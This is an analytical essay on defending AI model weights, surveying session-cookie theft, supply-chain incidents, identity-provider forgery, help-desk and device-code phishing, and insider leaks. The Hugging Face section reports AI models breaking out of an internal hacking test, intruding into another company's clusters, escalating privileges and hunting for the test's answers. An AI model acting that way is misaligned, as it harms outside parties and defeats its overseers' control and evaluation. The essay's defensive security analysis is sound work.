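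DBSC may not work even on a site that has installed it. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes failures at Report URI, which has been introducing DBSC to a growing random sample of users. The servers sometimes overwrote the record that a session was bound to a device. They then treated the browser as one that doesn't support DBSC and accepted an ordinary cookie, while the logs showed successful registrations. Logins through single sign-on also failed to bind, because the browser didn't send the cookie that the registration request needed. Users noticed neither failure. A company would do well to test DBSC by copying one of its own cookies to a second computer and checking that it stops working there.

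### Shorter sessions, managed computers and no fallbacks

Shortening sessions is easier than binding them and makes a copied token less useful, but it does little against an automated attacker. Grafnetter estimates that even 30 seconds would have been enough to replay a captured Microsoft login. Mollema's signed request was valid for only five minutes, but he could exchange it for a renewable token that lasted 90 days. So a company has to consider the longest-lived credential a session can produce, as well as the length of the session itself. Shorter sessions also mean more login prompts, which add to the fatigue that leads people to approve false ones.

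Managed devices are computers that the company configures and monitors. Allowing only these to log in blocks a thief who uses a stolen cookie or signature on his own machine, if the service checks the device each time. Mollema encountered this restriction because his passkey login carried no device identity. But he could use the login to register a new, fake device, and he considers strict device rules "usually not impossible" to get around. To detect the attack, he suggests searching for Windows Hello logins without a known device, which should be rare in normal use.

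A company that manages its computers can also keep the malware out. Grafnetter advises administrators to block unapproved programs and browser extensions, and to look for non-browser programs that request passkey signatures. These measures seem to me the most valuable, because nearly every attack in this section starts with such a program or extension. They also hinder research teams, whose members constantly install and run unfamiliar code.

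Disabling fallback login methods completely stops the downgrade attack, but attackers can still target enrolment and recovery, and they are already targeting enrolment. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes real attacks in which callers probably trick users into approving a passkey that belongs to the attacker.

### How often this happens outside the laboratory

These experiments show that an attack is possible against a particular version of a product. They don't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice, because the researchers chose the victim's software, put their own code on the machine and could try again when something failed. Vendors have since fixed several of the flaws.

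Two of the teams looked for real attacks and found none. Yadav and Seamons downloaded 152,526 Chrome extensions in September 2022, picked out 155 suspicious ones and ran each against a test login server. None interfered with the login, although the same setup caught every attack by their own malicious extension. Proofpoint had no evidence that anyone was using its downgrade method. It suggests that attackers don't bother because so many accounts still have weaker protection or none, and that most attackers lack the skill to build the attack.

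This is decent evidence that such attacks were rare where people looked, but much weaker evidence about a targeted theft. An extension written for one company's engineers might never appear in Chrome's store, and Grafnetter's replay attack set off no alarms, so a victim might not have known about it. Proofpoint's explanation also depends on easier targets being available, and someone who wants one particular model's weights can't get them from another company with weaker logins.

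## Incidents that began with malicious code or data

Most of the laboratory attackers started with their code already on the victim's machine. In a real theft, somebody has to get it there. Three companies have described intrusions, one of which began with malware on a laptop, another with a poisoned software library, and the third with a malicious dataset. In all three, the intruder collected credentials already inside the victim's systems and never had to get past a login page.

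None of the three incidents is a known theft of a frontier model's weights, so they can only illustrate how intruders reach the kinds of systems that surround weights. The accounts come mainly from the victims, who choose what to disclose and have customers to reassure. They also include little about how staff log in. CircleCI mentions two-factor login without naming the kind, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) doesn't mention the login method. We therefore have to look at the intruder's route to judge whether a passkey would have helped.

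### CircleCI: a session copied from a laptop

CircleCI runs automated tests and releases for other software companies. Its customers give it keys to their code and cloud accounts for this work, which makes it a good target for attackers who want to steal keys.

On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. CircleCI did not explain in its incident report how the malware arrived, but it told customers to search for files that included a Mac disk image called PTX-Player, so the engineer may have installed what looked like a media player. The malware copied the cookie of a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor login, and the intruder used it from another location to pose as the engineer.

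This engineer's job included generating access tokens for production, the live systems that serve customers, so the intruder could use one browser session to get into production. The intruder looked around on 19 December and copied data from some of the databases on 22 December, including customers' tokens, keys and environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords).

CircleCI had encrypted all of this data on disk, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program. Encrypted model weights have a similar weakness, because a server has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Disk encryption protects the data if the disk is stolen, but is much less effective against an intruder who controls the machine that uses the data.

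There is no record of anything stopping the intruder, whose last known activity in the production systems was on 22 December. CircleCI learned of the problem a week later, when a customer reported suspicious activity on its own GitHub account. By 4 January 2023 the company had worked out how he had got in. That afternoon it shut off the engineer's access and, two hours later, production access for nearly all employees. It replaced customers' GitHub tokens between 31 December and 7 January. By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to other systems, but the company acknowledged that it could not tell whether the intruder had used the other stolen keys.

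Thirteen days passed between the intruder infecting the laptop and the first warning, and copying out a terabyte of weights would take only a few hours.

A passkey at the login page would not have changed this outcome, because the malware stole the session cookie issued after login. But the cookie alone wouldn't have been enough if CircleCI had required a fresh touch of a security key each time someone generated a production token. The intruder would have had to go back to the infected laptop and trick the engineer into touching the key. The user studies suggest that this often works, but it takes longer and gives the victim a chance to notice.

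CircleCI made roughly this change afterwards, adding authentication steps for the employees who kept production access, to protect production if someone steals a session again. It also cut the number of those employees to a very small group and planned to make permissions expire sooner. I expect the smaller group to matter at least as much as the extra steps, since most stolen sessions would then give no access to production.

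### How a poisoned package reaches a developer

The code that software developers download every day is one of the easiest ways for malware like that on the CircleCI laptop to get onto their computers.

Most modern programs rely on libraries that other people wrote. JavaScript developers usually get theirs from npm, a public registry. When a developer installs one package, the npm tool also fetches every package it depends on, which can mean hundreds. Unless the project fixes exact versions, the tool generally picks the newest compatible release. A developer can therefore install a release published ten minutes earlier by a project they have never heard of.

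Packages can also contain scripts that run during installation. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) cites research by the security firm Qualys on packages whose scripts steal cloud credentials before the developer has run any of the application. In one wave, which affected 639 versions of 323 packages, the theft succeeded even if the developer cancelled the installation after the script had started. Such a script normally runs with the developer's rights on the computer, which is about the same access the laboratory attackers had at the start.

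The thieves are mostly after machine credentials. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* gives the security company Socket's list of what a victim should replace, in order of urgency: tokens for publishing to npm, tokens for GitHub, Amazon cloud credentials, tokens for Vault (a program that stores secrets) and tokens for Kubernetes (software many companies use to run programs on clusters). Trent also cites a 2026 report by the security company Rubrik, in which stealing credentials and other secrets was the main objective in about 52.5% of software supply-chain incidents.

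### Publishing under TanStack's name

TanStack is a set of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

The attacker didn't log in as anyone at TanStack to do this. TanStack's releases come from an automated build on GitHub. When the build runs, it receives a short-lived token that identifies the project to npm and authorizes it to publish new versions. This is supposed to be safer than a permanent publishing token because there is no lasting secret to steal.

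An entry in GitLab's advisory database lists three known types of weakness that the attacker combined. One of TanStack's automatic checks let a change proposed by an outsider run with more trust than it should have had. The outsider's code then left altered files in a cache that TanStack's own builds also used. When the release build loaded those files, the malicious code in them read the short-lived token from the build machine's memory and published the packages. According to a summary of TanStack's own account in traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker stole no npm tokens. Giving every TanStack maintainer a hardware security key would not have prevented the attack.

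It also undermines one of the usual checks on packages. npm packages can have provenance, a signed record of the project and build that produced them. If an attacker takes over the genuine build, the record is accurate but the package is still malicious. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, from the same campaign that hit TanStack, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the same thing happening in another campaign in September. Much like the signature from Mara's 9:00 login, provenance establishes only where something came from at one moment, and a hostile program running in the right place gets a genuine record.

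### What the malware took from OpenAI

The poisoned packages reached two employee devices at OpenAI. The malware then accessed a limited set of internal code repositories that the employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the malware stole some credentials from the repositories, and found that it took no other information or code.

The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Operating systems use these certificates to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with one might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates, worked with the platform companies to block new approvals under the old ones, and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates.

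To contain the intrusion, OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensics firm. It reported finding no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or compromised production systems or intellectual property, which presumably includes model weights. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how long the malware ran or how it was discovered.

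The two employees' permissions probably explain much of this result. The malware could open only what the employees could, which OpenAI describes as a small part of its code. We can't tell what the stolen credentials would have given access to if OpenAI had been slower to replace them.

OpenAI published these findings on 13 May, two days after the poisoned packages appeared and a day before an intruder began using a credential leaked from another victim, Grafana Labs. The company, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had run the malicious code on its build machines on 11 May. It replaced the leaked credentials the same day and believed it had found them all, but it had missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intruder first used that credential on the morning of 14 May, began copying the company's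 repositories a few hours later, and eventually took all of them. Grafana's security team learned of this on 16 May from the ransom demand he had published.

On 13 May, Grafana could truthfully have reported that it had seen no misuse of the stolen credentials. There is no sign that OpenAI also missed a stolen credential, but a finding of no misuse is much weaker after two days than after two months.

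Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its production systems were unaffected, and the security firm Mandiant examined the logs and found no evidence of tampering with the code that goes to users. To establish this after overlooking a single credential, Grafana's engineers audited 280 GitHub applications, scanned 1,200 repositories and stopped all non-critical code changes for more than a week. The company then began moving its repositories to a system that issues short-lived, narrowly limited credentials, so that any credential a thief finds later will probably have expired.

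### Why a delay would have blocked this package

An outside researcher detected the malicious TanStack versions within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers marked the versions as deprecated within the hour, and npm removed the files later that evening.

A package manager can be set to ignore releases younger than a chosen age. If OpenAI had set a minimum age of 24 hours, a developer who ran an install on the evening of 11 May would have received the previous day's TanStack release, which was clean. The malicious release would no longer have been in the registry by the time it was old enough to install.

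OpenAI was already introducing this control, a minimum release age, as one of several defences it had sped up after an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library. The rollout was phased, and the two infected devices hadn't yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Another of the defences, software to check the provenance of packages, would probably have helped less, since the packages really did come from TanStack's build.

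The delay works because someone else examines the package in the meantime. A campaign that hits dozens of popular libraries attracts researchers within minutes. An attacker who wants one company's weights could poison a single obscure library and write the code to activate only on that company's machines. Such a package might go unnoticed for weeks, so a one-day delay would not help. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. Still, it takes little effort and would have prevented this incident at OpenAI.

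A stronger login would not have prevented the theft at OpenAI, because the malware arrived on legitimate employees' devices and took credentials stored in files. Hardware security keys would have kept the employees' own login keys out of its reach, which would have simplified the cleanup. But OpenAI would still have had to replace every credential in the affected repositories.

### Hugging Face: a dataset that led to the clusters

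The third intruder didn't need an employee's device. Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its production servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, so they routinely open files from strangers.

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's own models used this to get inside. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had broken out of an internal test of hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers.

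Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads. The summary of the company's later technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes two flaws (quoted at length in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The first allowed the dataset's settings to point to files on the server, which then returned their contents, including the secrets and tokens that the processing program used. This did not require running any hostile code. The second flaw let the intruder run code inside the production cluster.

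From there the intruder moved from one machine credential to the next. The worst stretch was on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruder gained full control of one machine in the cluster at 19:53 UTC and had administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's internal clusters by 22:43.

Two decisions about credentials made this possible. The first was to keep 136 keys in one entry of the cluster's secret store, so anyone who could read that entry got all of them. One key let the intruder add its own devices to the company's private network. The second was to give full administrator rights to a single shared credential for a service that connected to many clusters. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere."

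The intruder also found a signing key, which is worse to lose than a token. A stolen token gives access only until it expires, but with the signing key the intruder could issue new identity tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine, for as long as the company kept using that key. Losing an identity provider's signing key is dangerous for the same reason.

### How far the intruder got, and what stopped it

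The intruder gained extensive access but used little of it. It opened five datasets, whose names and files suggest they held the test's challenges and solutions, and it read an internal database with records of search queries. It also obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes. Other customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

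This is only weak evidence that Hugging Face's inner defences worked. The intruder was looking for test answers and avoided doing damage even where it could have. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the intruder made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. A thief with the same administrator rights who wanted private models would have behaved differently. The published accounts don't establish how many of those models such a thief could have reached.

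Most of the intruder's roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, but the attack on Hugging Face still succeeded because each attempt took little effort and the intruder could try again immediately. A team of human attackers would need far longer to work through that many failed attempts.

Hugging Face's security team ended the intrusion on Monday 13 July by cutting off network access. In its first disclosure, the company credited an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts with detecting the compromise. The later timeline shows that several monitoring systems had issued alerts during the attack, but according to noze, nobody raised their priority as they should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also fixed the flaws in the dataset software, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the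 affected credentials.

It was difficult to work out which credentials to replace because the intruder had encoded the data it sent out. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, and investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding. A company that relied on the plain search would have left the other three quarters in use, and Grafana's experience suggests that a single one can be enough for an intruder to get in.

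The intruder used ordinary public websites, and even datasets on Hugging Face itself, to carry commands and results. Blocking suspicious destinations does little against this, because these sites are legitimate. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, would protect weights better. It would slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, though passwords and keys are small enough to fit under almost any cap.

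### Protecting credentials that no person uses

Better staff login would have made no difference at Hugging Face, because the intruder got in without any staff login. Delinea, which sells identity-security products, argues that the intruder never had to defeat an authentication control. It divides the escalation into twelve steps and counts ten of them as simply reading a credential. That count is generous, since Delinea's own labels mark only four of the steps as reads and one as running code. OpenAI's description of the attack also includes previously unknown software flaws. Even so, after the first break-in, the intruder mostly advanced by presenting valid credentials to systems that accepted them as designed.

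The useful defences here control where machine credentials are kept and how much each one can do. After the incident, Hugging Face stopped programs in its clusters from reaching the cloud service that gives a machine its own credentials. Separate credentials for each cluster would have limited a stolen credential to one cluster. Storing the 136 keys in separate places would have forced the intruder to break into more than one.

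Delinea recommends protecting signing keys with a service that signs on request and never releases the key. Mara's security key works the same way. An intruder who controls an authorised machine can still request signatures from either one, but only until the company removes him from the machine, whereas a copied key works until the company replaces it. The restricted interface that RAND suggests for weights applies the same idea to the model, though it doesn't protect the servers behind the interface.

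## Incidents in which the identity provider accepted the attacker

Mara's cloud console checks the identity provider's message, not her passkey, so an attacker who can produce or obtain such a message doesn't need her laptop, session or security key. Since 2020, attackers have forged these messages, talked help desks into handing over employees' accounts, and persuaded employees to approve the attackers' logins.

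### What the console checks

The message is a short signed statement, often in a format called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). It names the user, the identity provider, the service that should receive it and the time when it expires. The console already has the identity provider's public key, *p*. It accepts a statement *m* with signature *σ* at time *t* under roughly this condition:

$$\mathrm{Accept}(m,\sigma,t)\iff \mathrm{Verify}_{p}(m,\sigma)\,\land\,\mathrm{service}(m)=\text{console}\,\land\,t<\mathrm{expiry}(m)$$

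Mara's key doesn't appear in the statement. It can include a line recording that she used a phishing-resistant login, but the identity provider writes that line, and anyone with the provider's private key can write it too.

According to the US National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), the security of federated login depends directly on the components that check logins, assign privileges and sign statements. The agency didn't regard forged statements as a flaw in SAML itself. The cloud service works as designed, and an intruder who controls one of those components gains the trust placed in it.

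### Forged statements in the SolarWinds campaign

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, forged such statements in a campaign that began at SolarWinds, a company whose Orion software many US agencies used to manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, dates the first breach of SolarWinds to as early as January 2019. The intruders hid a backdoor in Orion, and customers then installed the compromised software. The Washington Times (2021) reported damage at nine federal agencies and 100 companies, with another 18,000 organisations potentially exposed.

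The backdoor gave the intruders access to many networks, and they chose to pursue only some of them. Microsoft (2020) describes how they stole credentials and gained privileges inside a network until they could create valid SAML statements. They could do this by copying the private key that the victim's identity provider used for signing, or by changing which identity providers the cloud service trusted, for example by adding one of their own. The second method doesn't require stealing a key.

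*Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the cloud services accepted the forged statements without checking them against the identity provider. Schneier on Security's *SVR Attacks on Microsoft 365* quotes the security firm Mandiant as saying that a forger could log in as any user without that user's password or second factor. Passkeys would not have helped at this step, because they strengthen the login, which the intruders skipped.

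Microsoft's president told Congress that forged statements harmed only about 15% of the victims, and that the intruders already had access to those victims' systems (Claims Journal, 2021). One of those victims was the US Treasury, which lost emails from dozens of officials. Researchers had published the technique in 2017. A Microsoft lobbyist said that nobody had ever used it in an actual attack, while the NSA said that attackers had been using it since at least 2017.

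The campaign ran for almost two years before the security firm FireEye discovered it. Microsoft later acknowledged that its programs weren't set up to detect the theft of the tools that grant cloud access. A forged statement does leave one trace, a login in the cloud service's logs with no matching record at the identity provider. CISA recommends searching for such mismatches, but this requires both sets of logs for the same period. The standard Microsoft licence kept audit logs for only 90 days and a more expensive one for a year. GAO found that agencies had preserved their data unevenly, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

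### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that investigates major incidents, describes how an espionage group affiliated with China read email in Microsoft's cloud. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, signed its own tokens with a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Each forged statement in the SolarWinds campaign worked against one victim, but this key was Microsoft's own, so a single theft exposed customers everywhere.

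That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumers and organisations, but at customers' request it had begun publishing both kinds in one place. It hadn't adequately updated the software that applications used to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted the consumer key. The stolen key and this flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

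The group was selective, and Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The first known access was on 15 May, but the group may have gained access earlier, since the usual logs went back only 30 days.

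The State Department noticed the breach first, on 15 June. The next day it got several alerts from Big Yellow Taxi, a rule its analysts had written to detect unusual applications opening mailboxes. The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. The Commerce Department, which didn't have the licence, learned of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June and couldn't examine the earlier activity because Microsoft hadn't collected the data.

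Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen credentials or compromised devices, and on its advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft realised only on 26 June that the tokens hadn't come from its own identity system. A company whose weights were stolen this way might likewise spend its first days searching engineers' laptops.

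When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published the theory that the key leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised it had no dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. It still thought the key had probably left the secure signing environment by mistake, and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account.

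The group had taken over such an account in 2021. It had infected the computer of an engineer at a company Microsoft later bought, captured an authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. If Microsoft's theory is right, the theft of the signing key began with a copied token, much as the CircleCI intrusion did. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the 2021 intrusion to the theft.

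Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key in late June, it saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. Passkeys might push attackers from phishing to other methods, but this group moved the other way, turning to phishing only after a better method had failed. Phishing-resistant login would have been useful at that point.

### A token that worked in every company

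In July 2025, Mollema, whose attack on Windows Hello keys came up earlier, found an even broader flaw in Entra ID (CVE-2025-55241). His *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes how a token from his own test environment could have given him administrator access to almost any organisation that used Entra ID.

A Microsoft service uses an Actor token to act on a user's behalf in another Microsoft service. Entra ID signs the Actor token, and the first service then wraps it in a second, unsigned token that names the user. Anyone with one Actor token could therefore impersonate any user in the same organisation for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke the token during that time.

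An old interface to Entra ID also failed to check which organisation the Actor token came from. When Mollema changed the organisation's identifier in the unsigned part, he expected the interface to reject it, but got an error that the user didn't exist. When he supplied the internal number of a real user in another of his test organisations, the interface returned that organisation's data.

An attacker would have needed the organisation's identifier, which is public, and a user's number, which comes from a sequence that Mollema thought an attacker could search in minutes to hours. The attacker could then have looked up the administrators, impersonated one and created new accounts with full privileges. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the settings where a company can require a passkey or a managed device, so stricter rules wouldn't have protected customers.

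Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers can't fully check this, because reading data through the old interface left no entries in their logs. Changes usually left an entry showing the administrator's username next to the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search that finds these entries.

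### When the help desk enrols the attacker

An attacker needn't forge anything if someone with the right permissions changes the account for him. A help desk restores access for employees who have lost their keys, so it can remove Mara's passkey and let a caller enrol a new one. The identity provider then issues genuine statements identifying the caller as Mara.

Criminals routinely trick help desks into giving them access to employees' accounts. A July 2025 update to a joint advisory by the FBI and agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain describes how members of the group Scattered Spider pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset passwords and transfer the second login factor to a device the group controls. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes nearly the same method, but there the attacker gets the help desk to reset only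 the password and then enrols an authenticator himself.

The stakes can be small. Briefly's *Payroll pirates conned the help desk, stole employee's pay* summarises a December 2025 case that the security firm Binary Defense investigated. The attacker called the help desk, claiming to be a physician who couldn't log in and had patients to see right away. The help desk reset the password and the second factor, and the attacker redirected the physician's salary. The investigators found no evidence of phishing. They assumed that the attacker had picked the target using a shared mailbox whose password came from an earlier breach.

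Other groups call the employee instead. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes extortionists who use the ShinyHunters name, collect single sign-on credentials through phone calls and fake login pages, and enrol their own devices. Google Cloud reports that another group, UNC6671, opens the security settings right after logging in and adds a device. UNC6671 logs in by relaying passwords and codes or approvals to the real site. Passkeys would block that login if the account accepted nothing weaker, but they wouldn't block an attack through a call to the help desk.

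Attackers now also enrol passkeys. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a phishing kit, iAuthFlow V2, that can register the attacker's own passkey on a victim's account. That passkey still works after the company changes the password and ends all open sessions, so the company also has to check every enrolled key during clean-up. *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks, reported by Microsoft in September, that used passkeys as the lure. Companies that introduce passkeys have to message their staff about enrolling them, and attackers can imitate those messages.

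### Logging in on the real page for somebody else

Some devices, such as smart TVs and printers, cannot easily show a login page. They display a short code instead, and the user enters it on another device and logs in there. Programmers use the same method for command-line tools on servers without a browser.

An attacker can start such a login on his own machine and send Mara the code, perhaps disguised as a video meeting ID. She enters it on Microsoft's genuine login page and touches her security key. The page's address is correct, so the passkey signs as it should. Microsoft then issues the tokens to the attacker's machine, because the login began there.

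Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had been using device code phishing since August 2024, about six months before publication. Its targets included governments, defence, telecommunications and technology companies, and universities in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. The group often posed as a prominent person on Signal, WhatsApp or Teams and built a relationship with the victim before sending a meeting invitation. Once it had access to an account, it searched the mailbox for words such as "password", "admin" and "secret", and sent more invitations to the victim's colleagues.

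A day after Microsoft's report, the group changed its method so that it could also register its own device in the victim's Entra ID. This gave it longer-lasting access. The tactic also weakens any rule that accepts a login merely because it comes from a registered device.

Microsoft first linked the group to Russian interests with moderate confidence. In July 2026, it concluded that the group was part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to the SVR. If both attributions are correct, the SVR was sending fake meeting invitations four years after it forged SAML statements in the SolarWinds campaign.

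Criminals soon used the technique too. Microsoft describes a later, much larger campaign that it links to EvilTokens, a phishing kit offered as a service. Codes expire after 15 minutes, so many earlier attempts failed because victims opened the email too late. The newer attackers requested the code only when the victim clicked the link, and often copied it to the victim's clipboard automatically. A victim who was already logged in only had to paste the code and confirm, without touching a security key. The attackers reserved their most invasive searches for people with financial authority, checking their email for information such as wire transfer details and pending invoices.

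Microsoft's report doesn't break down the victims by login method, so it doesn't show how many passkey users were tricked this way. But nothing in the login sequence would make a passkey fail.

Application-consent phishing works similarly. The attacker registers an application, perhaps named "Research Calendar", and sends Mara a link to the identity provider's genuine consent page. If she clicks "Accept", the application receives its own token to read her mail or files. CISA's free tool Sparrow lists such consents so administrators can look for ones they don't recognise. The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign also used applications, but they already had enough privileges to add their own credentials to existing ones, so they didn't need a user's consent.

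### Which of these attacks need a state

The SolarWinds campaign as a whole needed a capable and patient organisation, and the Microsoft key theft probably did too. The FBI and CISA judged Storm-0558, the group behind the key theft, highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems. Google linked Storm-0558 to the group that broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009.

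Forging is much easier than obtaining the signing key. Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes the NSA's warning that "a wealth of actors" could be using the technique, not only states. The AI models that broke into Hugging Face obtained a signing key within days. Mollema found his flaw alone, though few people know Entra ID as well as he does.

Help-desk calls and device codes require hardly any technical skill, but a state trying to steal model weights might still use them. The SVR used device codes because they worked, so it would be a mistake to leave these attacks to the fraud team.

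### Protecting the keys and the recovery process

An identity provider can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, which works like the signing service that Delinea recommended after the Hugging Face intrusion. This would have prevented the SolarWinds intruders from copying a key, but they could still have used their other method, which was to add a trusted provider.

It's harder to say whether such hardware would have stopped Storm-0558, since nobody has established how the attackers obtained the key. Replacing the key regularly would have stopped them. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic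 alert for keys that were too old.

Phishing-resistant login doesn't stop a help desk from resetting an account for an attacker. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends combining it with tight restrictions on resets, recovery and the enrolment of new devices, including extra verification and approval. It notes that groups using these methods typically don't deploy malware, so malware detection software on laptops has little to detect.

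A company can be strict about restoring accounts for employees who can reach the weights. If 40 employees have this access and each enrols a spare key on the first day, the company might have to restore a lost account only a few times a year. Each time, it could require the employee to appear in person and two administrators to approve the new key. This would be much harder to do for thousands of remote staff, whose accounts would remain easier to take over.

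Device codes are easier to deal with. Microsoft recommends blocking them wherever possible and limiting who may register devices. Research teams would probably need a few exceptions for servers without a browser. After an attack, ending a user's sessions can leave existing access tokens valid for up to an hour, which is long enough to download about 450 gigabytes at one gigabit per second. Microsoft therefore suggests temporarily disabling the account.

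### A separate identity system for the weights

A company can also give its weight storage a separate identity system, with its own accounts, administrators, signing keys and recovery. An attacker who forged a statement from the ordinary system could then read email and start meetings as Mara, but the weight storage would reject the statement. The office help desk couldn't reset her weight storage account either.

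This conflicts with the usual advice to put all identities in one place, which Microsoft gives in both of its device-code reports because one system is easier to monitor. But Microsoft also recommends not copying administrator and other highly privileged accounts between a company's own network and the cloud, so that a breach of one doesn't spread to the other. The accounts of people who can export weights seem to belong in the same category.

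Two Entra ID environments would not be separate enough, because Mollema's flaw crossed the boundaries between organisations and would have exposed both. A company's own server isn't automatically safer than a large provider's either, since the SolarWinds intruders forged their statements by breaking into identity servers that the victims ran themselves. A small system with a few dozen users and very few connected services would at least give attackers fewer ways in.

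Multi-party authorization depends on the same separation. Suppose exporting a model requires approval from both Mara and a colleague, Tom, and the storage system recognises both of them through the same identity provider. An attacker with the provider's signing key can forge a statement for each of them and supply both approvals. The rule still stops a dishonest employee acting alone, but it doesn't stop this attacker.

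Instead of trusting an identity provider's statement, the storage system could keep its own list of the approvers' public keys and verify their passkey signatures itself. The attacker would then need both physical keys or a way to change the list. This seems better for a few rare actions, although somebody still has to control who can edit the list.

Logs also need to be copied to a separate system with separate administrators. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to alter or switch off logging in the system he controls, and the provider may delete old records before anyone knows to look for them. Separate copies solve both problems, but only if the provider creates the records, which it would not have done for reads through Mollema's flaw.

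The weight storage should therefore keep its own log of every read, including which program made it and how much data it took. The State Department caught Storm-0558 with this kind of log. Its alert rule checked which applications were opening mailboxes, so it worked even though every login appeared valid. The rule had raised false alarms before, and these alerts could also have come from normal activity, but the analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

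## Leaks and thefts by people with legitimate access

Logging every read of the weights is less useful when the reader has permission, because the login is genuine, the program is the usual one, and the theft may happen later on a machine the developer doesn't control. Two of the best-known leaks of model weights probably happened this way.

### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta released the language model LLaMA in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, the company offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies soon spread through torrents. That June, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of the release and what it was changing now that anyone could get the model.

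CyberScoop doesn't identify the person who posted the link. The most likely source is a researcher Meta had approved, or someone who got a copy from one. Neither would have needed to log in as someone else.

The source of the second leak is clearer. In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reports that it matched or beat the best open model from Mistral, a French AI company, in most early tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers," according to VentureBeat. Mistral had given the customer a copy of the model to start working with, and the employee passed it on.

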